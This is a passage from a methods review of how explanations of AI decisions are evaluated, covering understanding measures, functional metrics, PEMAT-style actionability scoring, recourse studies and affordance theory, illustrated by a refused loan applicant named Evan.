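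The result at 85% is harder to attribute to noise in the test, because the scores were moderately reliable and most of the correlations were still well below the expected range. Part of the gap may arise because people in this group differed less in real ability, which would weaken the correlations even on a perfect test. If ratings rise by the same amount for each additional point of real accuracy, the expected correlations fall to roughly 0.17 to 0.27. The comparison between groups is also imprecise. With 51 people in each group, a correlation of 0.35 in one and zero in the other would not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.07). The five ratings also correlate so strongly with each other that they hardly count as separate confirmations. Baer and colleagues' interpretation may still be right, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from this group.

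The calculation also has weaknesses. KR-21 assumes that all the questions are equally difficult, that they test the same ability, and that luck on one question doesn't affect the next. Some curves were probably harder than others because the random wandering partly hid the peak or valley, and unequal difficulty makes the estimate too low. The standard deviations are also uncertain. If the one at 55% were a tenth smaller, the reliability would be 0.02, and if it were a tenth larger, 0.36. The adjustment for noise was designed for ordinary correlations, but Baer and colleagues used rank correlations. The conclusion about the 55% group doesn't depend on these details, because pure guessing would produce a standard deviation of about 0.112, close to the actual 0.125.

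The same problem affects another of their analyses. Within the fully correct group, they found correlations of 0.21 to 0.33 among people who scored at least 0.8 and near zero among the rest. They suggest that ratings may be least informative where they would matter most, but advise caution because both subgroups were small. Many people in the lower subgroup scored close to chance, so their scores may have differed mainly by luck.

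The average ratings are more informative, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over a group. These ratings rose with the quality of the explanation. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. But at 55% correctness, more than a third thought they understood even though only two of the 48 people could state the rule and the average score was barely above chance.

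How well a rating agrees with a test also depends on what people are asked to rate. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session, which they rated on how well it had prepared them for the test (r = −0.39 between error and rating). Satisfaction with the agent, which was mostly about enjoyment, was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). Unlike Baer and colleagues' participants, these people already knew their test results, which probably strengthened the first correlation.

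### Functional metrics and human results

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation in advance, so they estimate correctness with a functional metric and assume that a higher score means a more helpful explanation. Three studies tested this assumption with heatmaps for image classifiers, and none found a reliable link between the metrics and how well people performed.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's answers in one of three tasks. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers, and most also saw heatmaps from one of six methods. They then predicted its answers for new images without any heatmaps. The researchers scored each method by dividing its participants' accuracy by that of people who had never seen heatmaps. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background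 of the image, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about a third. None of the methods helped when the classifier distinguished two kinds of fox.

Colin and colleagues measured correctness with a deletion metric. A program removes the pixels that the heatmap marks as most important and records how much the classifier's confidence falls. A large fall suggests that the heatmap marked the pixels that influenced the classifier most. Methods that scored better on this metric were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful.

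*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a study in which 320 people without special expertise judged whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. The study also used three metrics to compare each heatmap with a box that someone had drawn around the object. The metrics' correlations with people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, and people often judged correctly when the heatmap was badly placed. One reason is that they could recognise many of the objects unaided. On everyday photographs, people did about as well with heatmaps from a program that ignored the classifier and highlighted the most conspicuous object.

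These low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Going by the study's numbers of participants and photographs, each heatmap received only about two judgements on average. An accuracy based on two answers is very unreliable, so it would correlate weakly even with a good metric. The metrics also didn't measure whether a heatmap was correct. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a heatmap that highlights the snow is correct, but it would get a low score for missing the dog.

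*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heatmap methods using ratings, tests of ability and functional metrics. The 166 participants had degrees, mostly in information or communication technology. In one test, they looked at heatmaps and estimated what percentage of images of a given kind the classifier would get right.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
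| Ratings of satisfaction and trust | No significant differences between methods |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation, 21.3 with LIME |
| Seven functional metrics | Guided Backpropagation scored best on four, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one |

The choice of method would therefore depend on the kind of measure. It would also depend on the metric, because Grad-CAM scored best on one of the three metrics for correctness and Guided Backpropagation on the other two. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that such conflicts can arise because metrics for correctness differ in which inputs they compare, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results. It is therefore risky to conclude from a single metric that correctness doesn't help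 people.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better estimates for the kinds of images whose heatmaps had better scores. Of the 21 relationships they tested, 12 were significant, five in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. But the study used only 12 kinds of images, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between kinds of images. Some kinds may have been harder to judge, so the significance tests probably make the relationships look more certain than they are.

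None of the three studies can isolate the effect of correctness, because their heatmaps also differed in other ways. Grad-CAM colours broad areas, LIME marks whole segments of an image, and Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges. A more correct method could also be harder to read, and the two effects could cancel out. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, the least complex heatmaps were the most useful. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the same kind of heatmap sideways, but their result applies to only one sort of error in an artificial task. Their AI also never made mistakes, so a heatmap that was accurate about the AI was also accurate about the curve. With the husky classifier, a heatmap can be accurate about the classifier while highlighting something irrelevant to the animal.

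Metrics for counterfactuals also match people's judgments poorly. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared seven metrics with people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Over all 85, only the metric for how much closer the altered case is to its new class than to any other correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. The other correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1, partly because relationships in different datasets cancelled out. Several metrics correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms (−0.38 to −0.64), and several correlated positively for obesity (0.37 to 0.52). With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, but a metric whose correlation with ratings can change sign between datasets is still a poor substitute for asking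 people.

### Bad measures or several kinds of understanding?

The measures may disagree because some of them are bad, in which case researchers should find the best one and stop using the others. Alternatively, understanding may consist of several abilities, as Speith and colleagues propose, and two good measures can then disagree because they measure different ones.

A study could test this by measuring each ability in two ways. For the curves, participants could take two separate prediction tests. They could also describe the rule in their own words and later pick it out from a list of five. If the two measures of knowing the rule agreed much better with each other than with the prediction scores, knowing the rule would look like a separate ability. If they agreed no better with each other than with the prediction scores, at least one of them would probably be a bad measure.

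Baer and colleagues had only one prediction test and one question about the rule, but the gap between predicting and stating the rule still looks more like a difference between abilities than a fault in the measures. At full correctness, the prediction scores were fairly reliable, and nearly everyone who could state the rule could also predict, while about half of those who predicted well could not state it. We would expect this if stating a rule is harder than predicting. But it would also happen if the open question missed people who knew the rule and described it badly, so a question with a list of possible rules would be a useful addition.

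The ratings correlated strongly with each other even though they covered qualities as different as completeness and helpfulness, which suggests that they mostly captured a general impression. Many people also thought they understood an AI they could barely predict. For both reasons, the ratings are a poor measure of ability. They may still be a good measure of how well people feel they understand, and researchers who use them for this purpose should report them as ratings of perceived understanding.

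Functional metrics don't measure understanding, but Baer and colleagues' results suggest that correctness can help people understand, though it isn't enough by itself. A correct explanation can therefore still confuse many readers.

If the bank averaged the different measures into one score for "understanding", it would lose information it needs. An applicant who predicts the model well but gives the wrong reason for his refusal might get the same score as one who knows the reason but predicts less well. The first needs someone to correct his reason, and the second may only need more examples.

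## Can actionability be measured?

An applicant may know exactly why the bank refused him and still be unable to do anything about it, so an understandable explanation isn't necessarily actionable. Researchers use the word "actionable" in several senses. Evan's letter might count as actionable if it names a feature that people can change, such as income, if Evan believes he can act on it, or only if he does act, for example by taking a second job. The letter could meet the first two definitions but not the third if it names his income and convinces him that he could earn more, but he does nothing.

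Each sense of actionability needs its own measure. A researcher can compare the letter with a list of changeable features without talking to anyone. To measure perceived actionability, she has to ask Evan what he believes. Actual actionability depends on what he does, so she may have to follow him for months to measure it.

### A checklist from health education

Health educators had a similar problem, because a patient can understand a leaflet about asthma and still not know what to do. Raters use the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), a checklist from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), to score each leaflet or video separately for understandability and actionability. Under PEMAT, a material is actionable when people of diverse backgrounds and levels of health literacy can identify what they can do, whether or not they do it.

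For a printed leaflet, the rater agrees or disagrees with 17 statements about understandability, such as "The material uses common, everyday language", and seven about actionability. One of the seven is "The material clearly identifies at least one action the user can take." Others concern whether the leaflet breaks actions into explicit steps and whether it provides a tool such as a checklist. Each agreement earns a point, and items that don't apply drop out:

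score = 100 × points / number of applicable items.

In AHRQ's example, a leaflet that earns 12 points on 15 applicable items gets 80%.

Evan's letters contain no charts or calculations, so five of the seven actionability items apply. A rater would probably give the counterfactual 0%, because it states a required income but no action. The directive states an action and addresses him directly, so it scores 2 out of 5, or 40%. The bank could raise that score to 80% by adding a checklist and explicit steps for finding a second job.

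In the developers' last round of testing, two people rated 46 materials. The kappas for single items ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 for understandability and from 0.35 to 0.76 for actionability. The lowest, 0.35, was for whether the material identifies at least one action, which is the core of the criterion. The developers had agreed to drop items below 0.40 but kept this one on theoretical grounds. They were probably right, since an actionability score that ignored whether there was an action would be pointless, even if it were reliable. But it is awkward that the raters disagreed on this item in a quarter of cases.

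Some of the low kappas may come from lopsided ratings, as in the earlier example with 78 yeses and 2 noes, where kappa was 0.05. The developers therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of yeses. In that example π is 0.88, chance agreement is 0.21 and AC1 is 0.75. Vishnevetsky, Walters and Tan (2018), in *Interrater reliability of the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT)*, had two people rate each of 110 materials. The median AC1 was 0.92 for understandability and 0.93 for actionability, although eight items fell below 0.81. Part of the gap between these figures and the much lower original kappas comes from using a different statistic.

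All of them also describe single items, whereas most people will use the percentage. The developers averaged the items' reliability but didn't calculate the reliability of the percentage, which can't be inferred from that average. Suppose one rater gives Evan's letter points only for naming an action and addressing him directly, and another gives it points only for the steps and the checklist. They agree on one of the five items, yet both arrive at 40%. If two raters instead agree on three items and one is stricter on the other two, their scores are 40 points apart.

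Among later studies that did examine the percentages, *Translation, Cross-Cultural Adaptation, and Validation of the Japanese Version* reports intraclass correlations above 0.7 for both scores. An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the materials. It tends to be higher when the materials differ a lot, and here the middle half of the printed materials ranged from 45% to 92% on actionability. A bank comparing four drafts of one letter should expect a lower correlation. Results also depend on the raters. Four people who rated health materials for farmworkers in 2020 failed to reach acceptable agreement after three attempts at calibration, and averaged their scores instead. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, which used PEMAT on chatbots' answers to dental patients,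 also averaged the scores of three raters and kept understandability and actionability separate.

To test validity, the developers gave 47 people a selection from 12 materials and asked them questions about the content. People answered 76% of the questions correctly for materials with high actionability scores and 63% for those with low ones (p = 0.03). For materials with high and low understandability scores, the figures were 76% and 75%. Across the materials, people's results correlated with the actionability score at 0.87 and with the understandability score at only 0.12. Twelve materials is a very small sample, and all the participants had adequate health literacy, which may have hidden differences in understandability. Still, this is decent evidence that a rater with a checklist can predict whether readers will know what to do, although the developers didn't examine whether anyone did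 it.

### Changeable for whom?

Under PEMAT, the bank's directive earns its point for "take a second job" whether or not Evan can take one. Researchers who generate explanations by computer often make a similar assumption. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) includes actionability in a checklist for explanation methods and gives an example from banking. An applicant can act on a counterfactual about her number of loans by paying one off, but she can't act on one about her age. A programmer can forbid counterfactuals that change age or race and then truthfully report that every counterfactual the program produces is actionable in this sense.

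Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, object that such a list describes people in general. Income is changeable for most applicants but perhaps not for one who cares for a sick parent. They call this a hard constraint, because it removes the feature from that person's options. Soft constraints concern how difficult the remaining changes are. If cost(xᵢ) is the standard cost of changing feature i, the cost for a particular user u is

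costᵤ = Σ wᵤ,ᵢ × cost(xᵢ),

where wᵤ,ᵢ is how hard that user finds it to change the feature. Suppose the model would approve Evan if he earned $42,000 or asked for only $8,000, and the standard costs of these changes are 1 and 1.5. Without weights, the program recommends the higher income. If Evan rates the difficulty of earning more at 5 and of borrowing less at 2, the costs become 5 and 3, and the program recommends the smaller loan.

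The bank could collect this information before it writes the letter. Budde and colleagues suggest asking people to sort features into those they can and can't change, and optionally to rank or rate the difficulty of each change. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, hard constraints made recommendations less plausible and less likely to reverse the decision. They conclude that some people can't be given a workable recommendation. Their method also showed that the difficulty and plausibility of the recommended changes differed between social groups. A bank that counted changeable features from a general list would miss these group differences and wouldn't identify the people who have no workable recommendation.

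An explanation that names a changeable feature still may not tell a person what to do. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) distinguishes explanations of why a person was refused from recommendations of what to do. A recommendation also supplies an explanation, because working out the effects of an action shows which inputs have to change, but an explanation doesn't necessarily supply a recommendation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives one reason: treating a counterfactual as advice assumes that its features are independent. If Evan borrows money to retrain for a better job, his income may rise while his credit rating falls, and the counterfactual showed that he would get the loan only if his rating stayed the same.

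### Seven questions for the applicant

One way to measure actionability is to ask the applicant, because he knows more about his own circumstances than the bank does. Singh and colleagues try to do this with the questionnaire that supplied the clarity ratings for three of Evan's letters. They define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision.

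Singh and colleagues took their questions from PEMAT and four other instruments, which covered management research, online security advice, patients' satisfaction with medical decisions and patients' confidence in making them. They reduced the initial 22 questions on eight topics to seven on five topics by removing overlaps and whatever seemed irrelevant to AI. They also reworded the questions from the user's point of view, so applicants say whether they can identify an action, whereas PEMAT's raters judge whether a leaflet identifies one.

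The researchers recruited 165 people online to test the questionnaire and divided them between two studies. About half the people in each study saw decisions about loans. The others saw predictions that an employee would resign or stay, and imagined being that employee's supervisor. In one study, participants read two explanations at a time and chose the "more actionable" one. The researchers didn't define the word, because a definition would have steered people towards the questionnaire's meaning of it. Participants chose directives over counterfactuals and counterfactuals over prototypes, and all these differences were significant for both loans and employees.

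In the other study, different people used the seven questions to rate one explanation of each type. The table shows the p-values for the differences between types, with significant values in bold.

| What participants rated | Directive vs counterfactual, loans | Directive vs counterfactual, employees | Counterfactual vs prototype, loans | Counterfactual vs prototype, employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
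| Clear and easy to understand | 0.82 | 0.87 | **0.003** | **0.006** |
| Helps me understand the reasons | **<0.001** | 0.96 | **<0.001** | **0.006** |
| Relevant to my circumstances | 0.94 | 0.84 | **0.02** | 0.44 |
| Socially appropriate | 0.88 | 0.97 | **0.009** | 0.61 |
| Lets me correct misunderstandings about me | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.07 | **0.01** |
| Lets me identify a feasible action | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.12 | **0.002** |
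| Lets me break an action into steps | **0.008** | **0.003** | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Directives and counterfactuals differed on two of the seven questions for loans and on one for employees. One of the loan results is doubtful. According to the paper, directives did better than both other types at clarifying the reasons for a loan decision. If counterfactuals came second, the gap between directives and prototypes would be the widest of the three and would have the smallest p-value. Its p-value is the largest, 0.002, so either the order or one of the figures is probably wrong. Directives and counterfactuals therefore clearly differed only on the question about steps, for both loans and employees.

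Singh and colleagues conclude that the agreement between the two studies supports the questionnaire. The agreement is clearest for the two extremes, since directives scored significantly higher than prototypes on all seven questions for loans and on five for employees. But many other questionnaires would have produced the same result. For example, one that measured only clarity would also have ranked prototypes last, because participants found them less clear than the other two types. The loan results make this a particular concern, because counterfactuals scored significantly higher than prototypes on the four questions about clarity, reasons, relevance and tact, but not on the three about correcting mistakes and taking action.

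The study may have missed some differences, which is a reason not to be too harsh. People who must choose between two letters can express a slight preference that disappears when they rate each letter separately, as in Rossberg and colleagues' study of clear features. Participants also rated each type of explanation in a different scenario, which added noise. The bank had approved the loan in two of the four loan scenarios. Each participant saw three of the four, and so rated at least one explanation of a decision that most applicants would want to keep. A study with only refusals, and with more than 42 people rating loans, might have found more differences.

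The lack of a difference on feasible actions may be informative. One participant said that a counterfactual might not spell out any action, but that an average person would know how to improve a credit score. If many people think this way, then for readers who can work out the missing step, a counterfactual is nearly as actionable as a directive. It would be much less actionable for someone who has never had a credit card.

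It is debatable whether the questions about clarity and reasons belong in the questionnaire. Singh and colleagues include them because several older instruments did, and because they think advice without an understanding of the decision is only a recommendation. But people can follow a recommendation they don't understand, as patients do when they finish a course of antibiotics. If the bank wants to know whether understanding leads applicants to act, it can't count understanding as part of actionability, because a higher understanding score would then automatically raise the actionability score. Singh and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by analysing each question separately. If the bank added up the answers, a clear and tactful letter that suggested no action could still get a respectable total.

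Both studies also measured perception. The participants had no real loan refusal to act on, so the agreement is between two sets of opinions about imaginary situations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the relationship between perception and behaviour to later research.

### Asking people what they would change

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, went a step further by testing whether people could pick the right change. The study asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's AI had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter received no explanation. Another quarter saw the complete scoring rule, which gave points for each input and required a total of about 210. Their total was 201. The third group saw a bar chart of feature attributions produced with the Shapley method. The last group read two counterfactuals,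 stating that the AI would have approved a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or one lasting less than 12 months.

Participants first rated statements from 1 to 7. For actionability, they rated the statement that, if they could reapply, "you have the means to modify your credit demand" and get the loan. They then answered two test questions on each criterion. For actionability, they chose between a larger and a smaller loan and between a longer and a shorter one, or said they didn't know. For understandability, they said whether two of their inputs had worked for or against them. Asterisks in the table mark significant differences from the group without an explanation.

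| Measure | No explanation | Scoring rule | Attribution | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability, rated (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90* | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Understandability, tested (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36* | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| Actionability, rated (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84* | 4.46* | 4.86* |
| Actionability, tested (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36* | 0.55 | 1.05* |

Ratings and tests diverged most for the attribution. It made people feel more able to change their application, but they did barely better on the test than people who had seen no explanation (p = 0.6). John-Mathews suggests that the bars gave them a false sense of having enough information, since the bars didn't show how a different amount or duration would have affected the decision. The same people did best on the understandability test, so the attribution helped them understand the decision but not change it.

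The scoring rule and the counterfactuals received almost the same actionability ratings, but people did better on the test with the scoring rule. People rated the scoring rule as more understandable than the attribution, but those given the attribution did better on the understandability test. John-Mathews reports significance only for comparisons with the group given no explanation, so these smaller reversals could be partly chance.

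In the actionability test, the right answer to the question about the amount was to ask for €3,500, because this AI rated larger loans more favourably, up to a point. Most people would expect a bank to prefer lending less. This probably explains why the group without an explanation averaged only 0.49 correct answers, when guessing at random between the two amounts and the two durations would have averaged 1. It may also explain why people with counterfactuals averaged just 1.05, although both answers followed directly from what they had read. Some may have remembered the figures but not believed them.

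It is also questionable whether borrowing more than twice what Evan wanted should count as a successful action. His application would be approved, but he would then have to repay €3,500. His goal is presumably to afford whatever he needed the money for, and a test that scores only the model's decision can give a high score to advice that leaves him worse off.

In a later study, task scores and ratings disagreed less than the significance tests suggest. In *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025), 34 people used a chatbot that turned counterfactuals into advice on reducing the risk of heart disease. The 20 people who had used such chatbots before did significantly better on three tasks than the 14 novices (p = 0.006), but didn't rate the advice as significantly more actionable (p = 0.087). The published statistics imply that, if you picked one person from each group at random,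 the experienced one would have the higher task score about 78% of the time and the higher rating about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. A larger study might have found both differences significant.

The tasks also measured more than actionability. Participants had to say why the patient was at risk, how to reduce the risk, and what would happen if the patient changed a habit such as drinking. In Speith and colleagues' terms, these tasks test explaining, intervening and predicting. Only two of the 34 people failed the task about reducing the risk, while there were ten failures on the other two. The experienced users' advantage in "actionability" was therefore probably mostly in explaining and predicting.

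### Sixty things a reader might do

These tests allow for only one kind of action, changing the inputs to get a better output. Evan could also ask a debt adviser for help, complain, or try another bank. A doctor who reads an AI's explanation doesn't want to change the patient's data, but may want to phone a colleague.

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) used interviews with nine doctors and five teachers to find out what people want to do with explanations. The doctors imagined using an AI that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one that places students in computer science courses. Looking at a mock screen, they described what they would do and what information they would need. From the transcripts, the researchers compiled a catalogue of 12 kinds of information and 60 actions, and recorded which actions people connected with which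 information.

| Kind of action | Number in the catalogue | Example | Mentions in the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the AI system | 13 | Request more information | 200 |
| Action outside the system | 17 | Consult another person about a decision | 270 |
| Mental action | 30 | Compare the output with other knowledge | 2,190 |

The catalogue is mainly useful for turning a vague claim into a prediction. It is hard to prove wrong a developer's claim that her explanation is actionable. Mansi and colleagues want her to state which information should lead to which action, and then check whether it does. In their example, an AI estimates which children are at risk of violence, and its developers might expect the risk score to change welfare workers' decisions about which cases to investigate. If few workers change their decisions, and they say instead that they need to discuss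 cases with colleagues, the developers learn that their expectation was wrong and what to build next.

The bank could write a similar prediction for its directive letter: "Within six months, more refused applicants will raise their income or apply for a smaller loan if we send them this letter than if we send them only the refusal." This prediction can turn out to be false, unlike a rating of 4 out of 5. But the bank has to choose the action before it sees the data. If it tested all 60 actions at the usual 5% level and the letter affected none of them, it would still have about a 95% chance of finding at least one "significant" result, assuming the actions were independent.

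The catalogue is weaker as a measure of actionability because it includes mental actions, such as understanding the model and trusting it more. One doctor who mentioned greater trust added, "I know that's not an active verb." Mansi and colleagues reply that such changes affect what people do later, and that their participants valued them. This is true, but if understanding the model is an action, then every explanation that people understand is actionable, and the bank has no reason to distinguish actionability from understandability. It seems better to record mental actions as possible causes of visible ones. The bank could then check whether applicants who understand the income threshold are more likely to look for extra work.

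The number of mentions is also weak evidence that mental actions matter most. The screen didn't respond to clicks, and the researchers asked participants to think aloud, so they had little to report except thoughts. All 14 participants were professionals who use AI to make decisions about others. A catalogue based on interviews with refused applicants would probably list fewer consultations with colleagues and more attempts to find money.

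### Following people who act

Singh and colleagues argue that measuring actual actionability is only worth the effort once a questionnaire looks promising. But testing the questionnaire means comparing its results with people's behaviour, so someone has to measure that behaviour at some point.

The closest example comes from ordinary credit scoring. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans. Some received messages saying they could look up their FICO Score, a common US measure of creditworthiness. The messages significantly reduced late payments and raised recipients' scores. In a survey, recipients were also less likely to overestimate their scores. The researchers could observe people's financial behavior over time instead of relying on what they said they would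 do.

The experiment did not test explanations of an AI's refusal, and the borrowers hadn't necessarily applied for anything. A presentation by Sallie Mae, the lender, gives examples of reasons for a low score, such as owing too much on credit cards, but it doesn't establish that the borrowers in the experiment saw such reasons. They may have paid on time because the messages reminded them that their credit was being scored. An explanation could work the same way. If Evan receives a personal letter from the bank and starts looking for a second job, the cause might be the advice or just the attention.

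The bank could separate these effects by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive a letter with only the refusal, one with a placebic explanation like those in Shymanski and colleagues' experiment, or one with the directive. Any advantage of the directive over the placebic letter would come from its content. Comparing applicants who followed the advice with those who ignored it would be much less informative, because people who can easily earn more are also more likely to try.

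Such a study has to be large, because few people will act. Suppose 10% of applicants who get the placebic letter raise their income within six months, compared with 15% of those who get the directive letter. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the bank would need about 680 people per group. Singh and colleagues calculated that they needed 40 per condition to detect a medium-sized difference in ratings. This gap in sample size largely explains why researchers usually measure only ratings.

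Even a large study would miss some successes. Evan might read the directive, work out that a second job would leave him no time to see his children, and decide to do without the loan. The letter helped him make a good decision, but in the bank's records he looks like someone who threw it away. The bank would therefore have to ask at least some of the applicants who did nothing why. Some will say they didn't notice they had any options, which is a different failure from having options they couldn't realistically take.

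Even applicants who successfully act on the advice may not get a loan. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) shows that advice can stop working when many people follow it. Suppose the bank's model favours applicants with a savings account, because careful people tend to have one, and the bank advises everyone it refuses to open an account. Soon careless applicants have accounts too. When the bank refits its model to the new data, the model gives the account little weight, and the bank refuses some of the people who followed its advice. The paper recommends advising people to change only things that affect the outcome, in this case whether they repay.

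The bank should therefore record what applicants changed separately from whether it approved them. If Evan reapplies with an income of $43,000, the bank can run his application through both the old model and the new one. If only the old model approves him, the letter was accurate and he acted on it, but the advice went out of date before he reapplied.

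## Can affordance be measured?

Some refused applicants do nothing because they never notice what they could do. In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James J. Gibson coined a word that covers such unnoticed options. An affordance is what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a bench that is knee-high for an adult is too high for a small child. Gibson concluded that nobody can measure an affordance "as we measure in physics", because the measurement must include the animal as well as the object. He also held that affordances don't depend on what a person needs or notices, so a postbox affords posting a letter even to someone who has nothing to post.

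### Possible and perceived actions

Donald Norman popularized the word "affordance" among designers with a 1988 book. He later admitted that he had really been writing about perceived affordances, the actions that a person thinks are possible. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, points out that people can already click on every pixel of a computer screen. A designer who draws a button is therefore only showing the user where a click will do something useful.

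Much of what a bank writes to Evan works like that button. If the bank will review any refusal on request, Evan can get a review whether or not his letter mentions it. Other affordances come from the letter itself. For example, he can compare the bank's figure for his income with his payslip only if the letter gives that figure.

Both meanings spread in human-computer interaction research. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, reviewed 19 papers in the field and found that eight followed Gibson, six followed Norman and five followed neither. Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, had already offered a way to distinguish the meanings by separating the possible action from the information about it.

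| | The action is possible | The action is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Information suggests the action** | Perceptible affordance | False affordance |
| **No information suggests it** | Hidden affordance | Correct rejection |

*Affordances Theory* (Pan, 2026) gives the example of a photo that users can enlarge by pinching, with no sign that they can do so. The photo has a hidden affordance. Underlined blue text that does nothing when clicked has a false affordance. McGrenere and Ho object to the term "false affordance" because the information is false, not the affordance.

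Affordance therefore differs from actionability, which requires more than making an action possible. Suppose Evan's letter gives his income as $20,000 when he earns $30,000. The letter makes it possible for him to catch the mistake, so it has this affordance even if he never looks at the figure. But if he never looks, the letter hasn't helped him identify a step. Conversely, people in John-Mathews's study wrongly perceived feature attributions as actionable, which comes close to a false affordance, although the right changes did exist.

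### A thesis that adopted the term

*How interpretable is explainable?* (Lensen, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, includes affordance as a criterion in a framework for assessing how interpretable AI explanations are to laypeople. The first version of the framework had 17 factors, including "intuitive understandability", which Lensen defined as how easily people can understand a model's decision-making without additional explanation or knowledge. He changed this factor to affordance after three of the 12 experts he interviewed suggested that it might need to become affordance.

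The new name hardly changed the meaning. The revised guidelines group affordance with relevance to the user, and under them a model should fit people's intuition and knowledge and need no further explanation. This is much closer to understandability than to anything in Gibson, Norman or Gaver, because it doesn't involve actions. Lensen put actions under a separate factor, actionability.

The experts suggested several ways to make the framework usable. Eight wanted specific metrics for the factors, five wanted step-by-step guidelines for developers, and three suggested tools such as questionnaires and forms. Two advised Lensen to separate factors that are easy to measure, such as the number of causes an explanation gives, from abstract ones, such as transparency. Two questioned whether the thesis needed to cover how to measure every factor, and both had also proposed affordance.

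Lensen then surveyed more than 200 people, who imagined having various symptoms and consulting a self-diagnosis app. They saw six sets of three explanations and ranked the explanations in each set by "natural understandability" and general satisfaction. In the set that dealt with affordance, one explanation was high in affordance and in coherence with prior beliefs but low in abnormality (it didn't stress anything unusual). Another had the opposite profile, and the third was in between. The rankings therefore can't show which of the three qualities people responded to. Lensen acknowledged part of the problem, noting that greater coherence with prior beliefs automatically brings greater affordance. The test is also somewhat circular, because affordance in his sense is nearly the same as the natural understandability that people were ranking. Testing affordance in Gibson's sense would have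 meant asking people what they could do after reading each explanation.

### Counting hits and misses

No validated measure of affordance for AI explanations appears to exist, but researchers have built affordance questionnaires for other technologies. *Perceived Design Affordance of New Products* presents one for consumer goods. Another covers social media in organisations, but the number of affordances it measures is disputed. Its developers expected 11, but their exploratory factor analysis produced six. *Extending Rice Et Al. (2017)* (2021) defends the original 11 with a confirmatory analysis of two new samples.

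Adapting one of these questionnaires would not be enough, because Evan can't rate an option he hasn't noticed. Gaver's distinctions suggest a different kind of test:

1. List actions that a reader might consider, including some that are impossible.
2. Establish which of them are really possible for this reader.
3. Give him the explanation and ask what he could do now.
4. Count the possible actions he names (hits), the possible ones he leaves out (misses) and the impossible ones he names (false alarms).

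The list should describe each action together with its result. Evan can send the bank any application he likes, just as he can click on any pixel, so the researcher learns nothing from listing "reapply" without its result.

In an invented example, the bank sends Evan the directive, which recommends a second job, and tells him that he may ask a loan officer to review the refusal and may see the data the bank used. Six of the ten actions on the researcher's list are possible. Evan names five as possible and is right about four.

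| Action and result | Possible? | In the letter? | Named? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the loan by earning over $42,000 with a second job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| Have a loan officer review the refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| Get a smaller loan from this bank | Yes | No | Yes | Hit |
| Get free help from a debt adviser | Yes | No | Yes | Hit |
| See the data the bank used | Yes | Yes | No | Miss |
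| Get the same loan from a credit union | Yes | No | No | Miss |
| Get the loan by finding a guarantor | No | No | Yes | False alarm |
| Get the loan by repaying over a longer period | No | No | No | Correct rejection |
| Get the loan by closing an old credit card | No | No | No | Correct rejection |
| Get the loan by reapplying unchanged next month | No | No | No | Correct rejection |

His scores are

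hit rate = 4/6 ≈ 67%, false-alarm rate = 1/4 = 25%.

The researcher needs both rates, because a reader who thinks everything is possible would have a perfect hit rate. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives that reader a score of 0 and Evan a score of about 42 points.

The two misses need different remedies. The letter mentioned the data, so Evan overlooked an affordance that was perceptible in Gaver's sense. A more prominent sentence might help. The credit union was a hidden affordance, which the bank could reveal only by adding information. The guarantor was Evan's own guess, since nothing in the letter suggested one. He may also have known about debt advisers already, so the bank would need a comparison group that received only the refusal.

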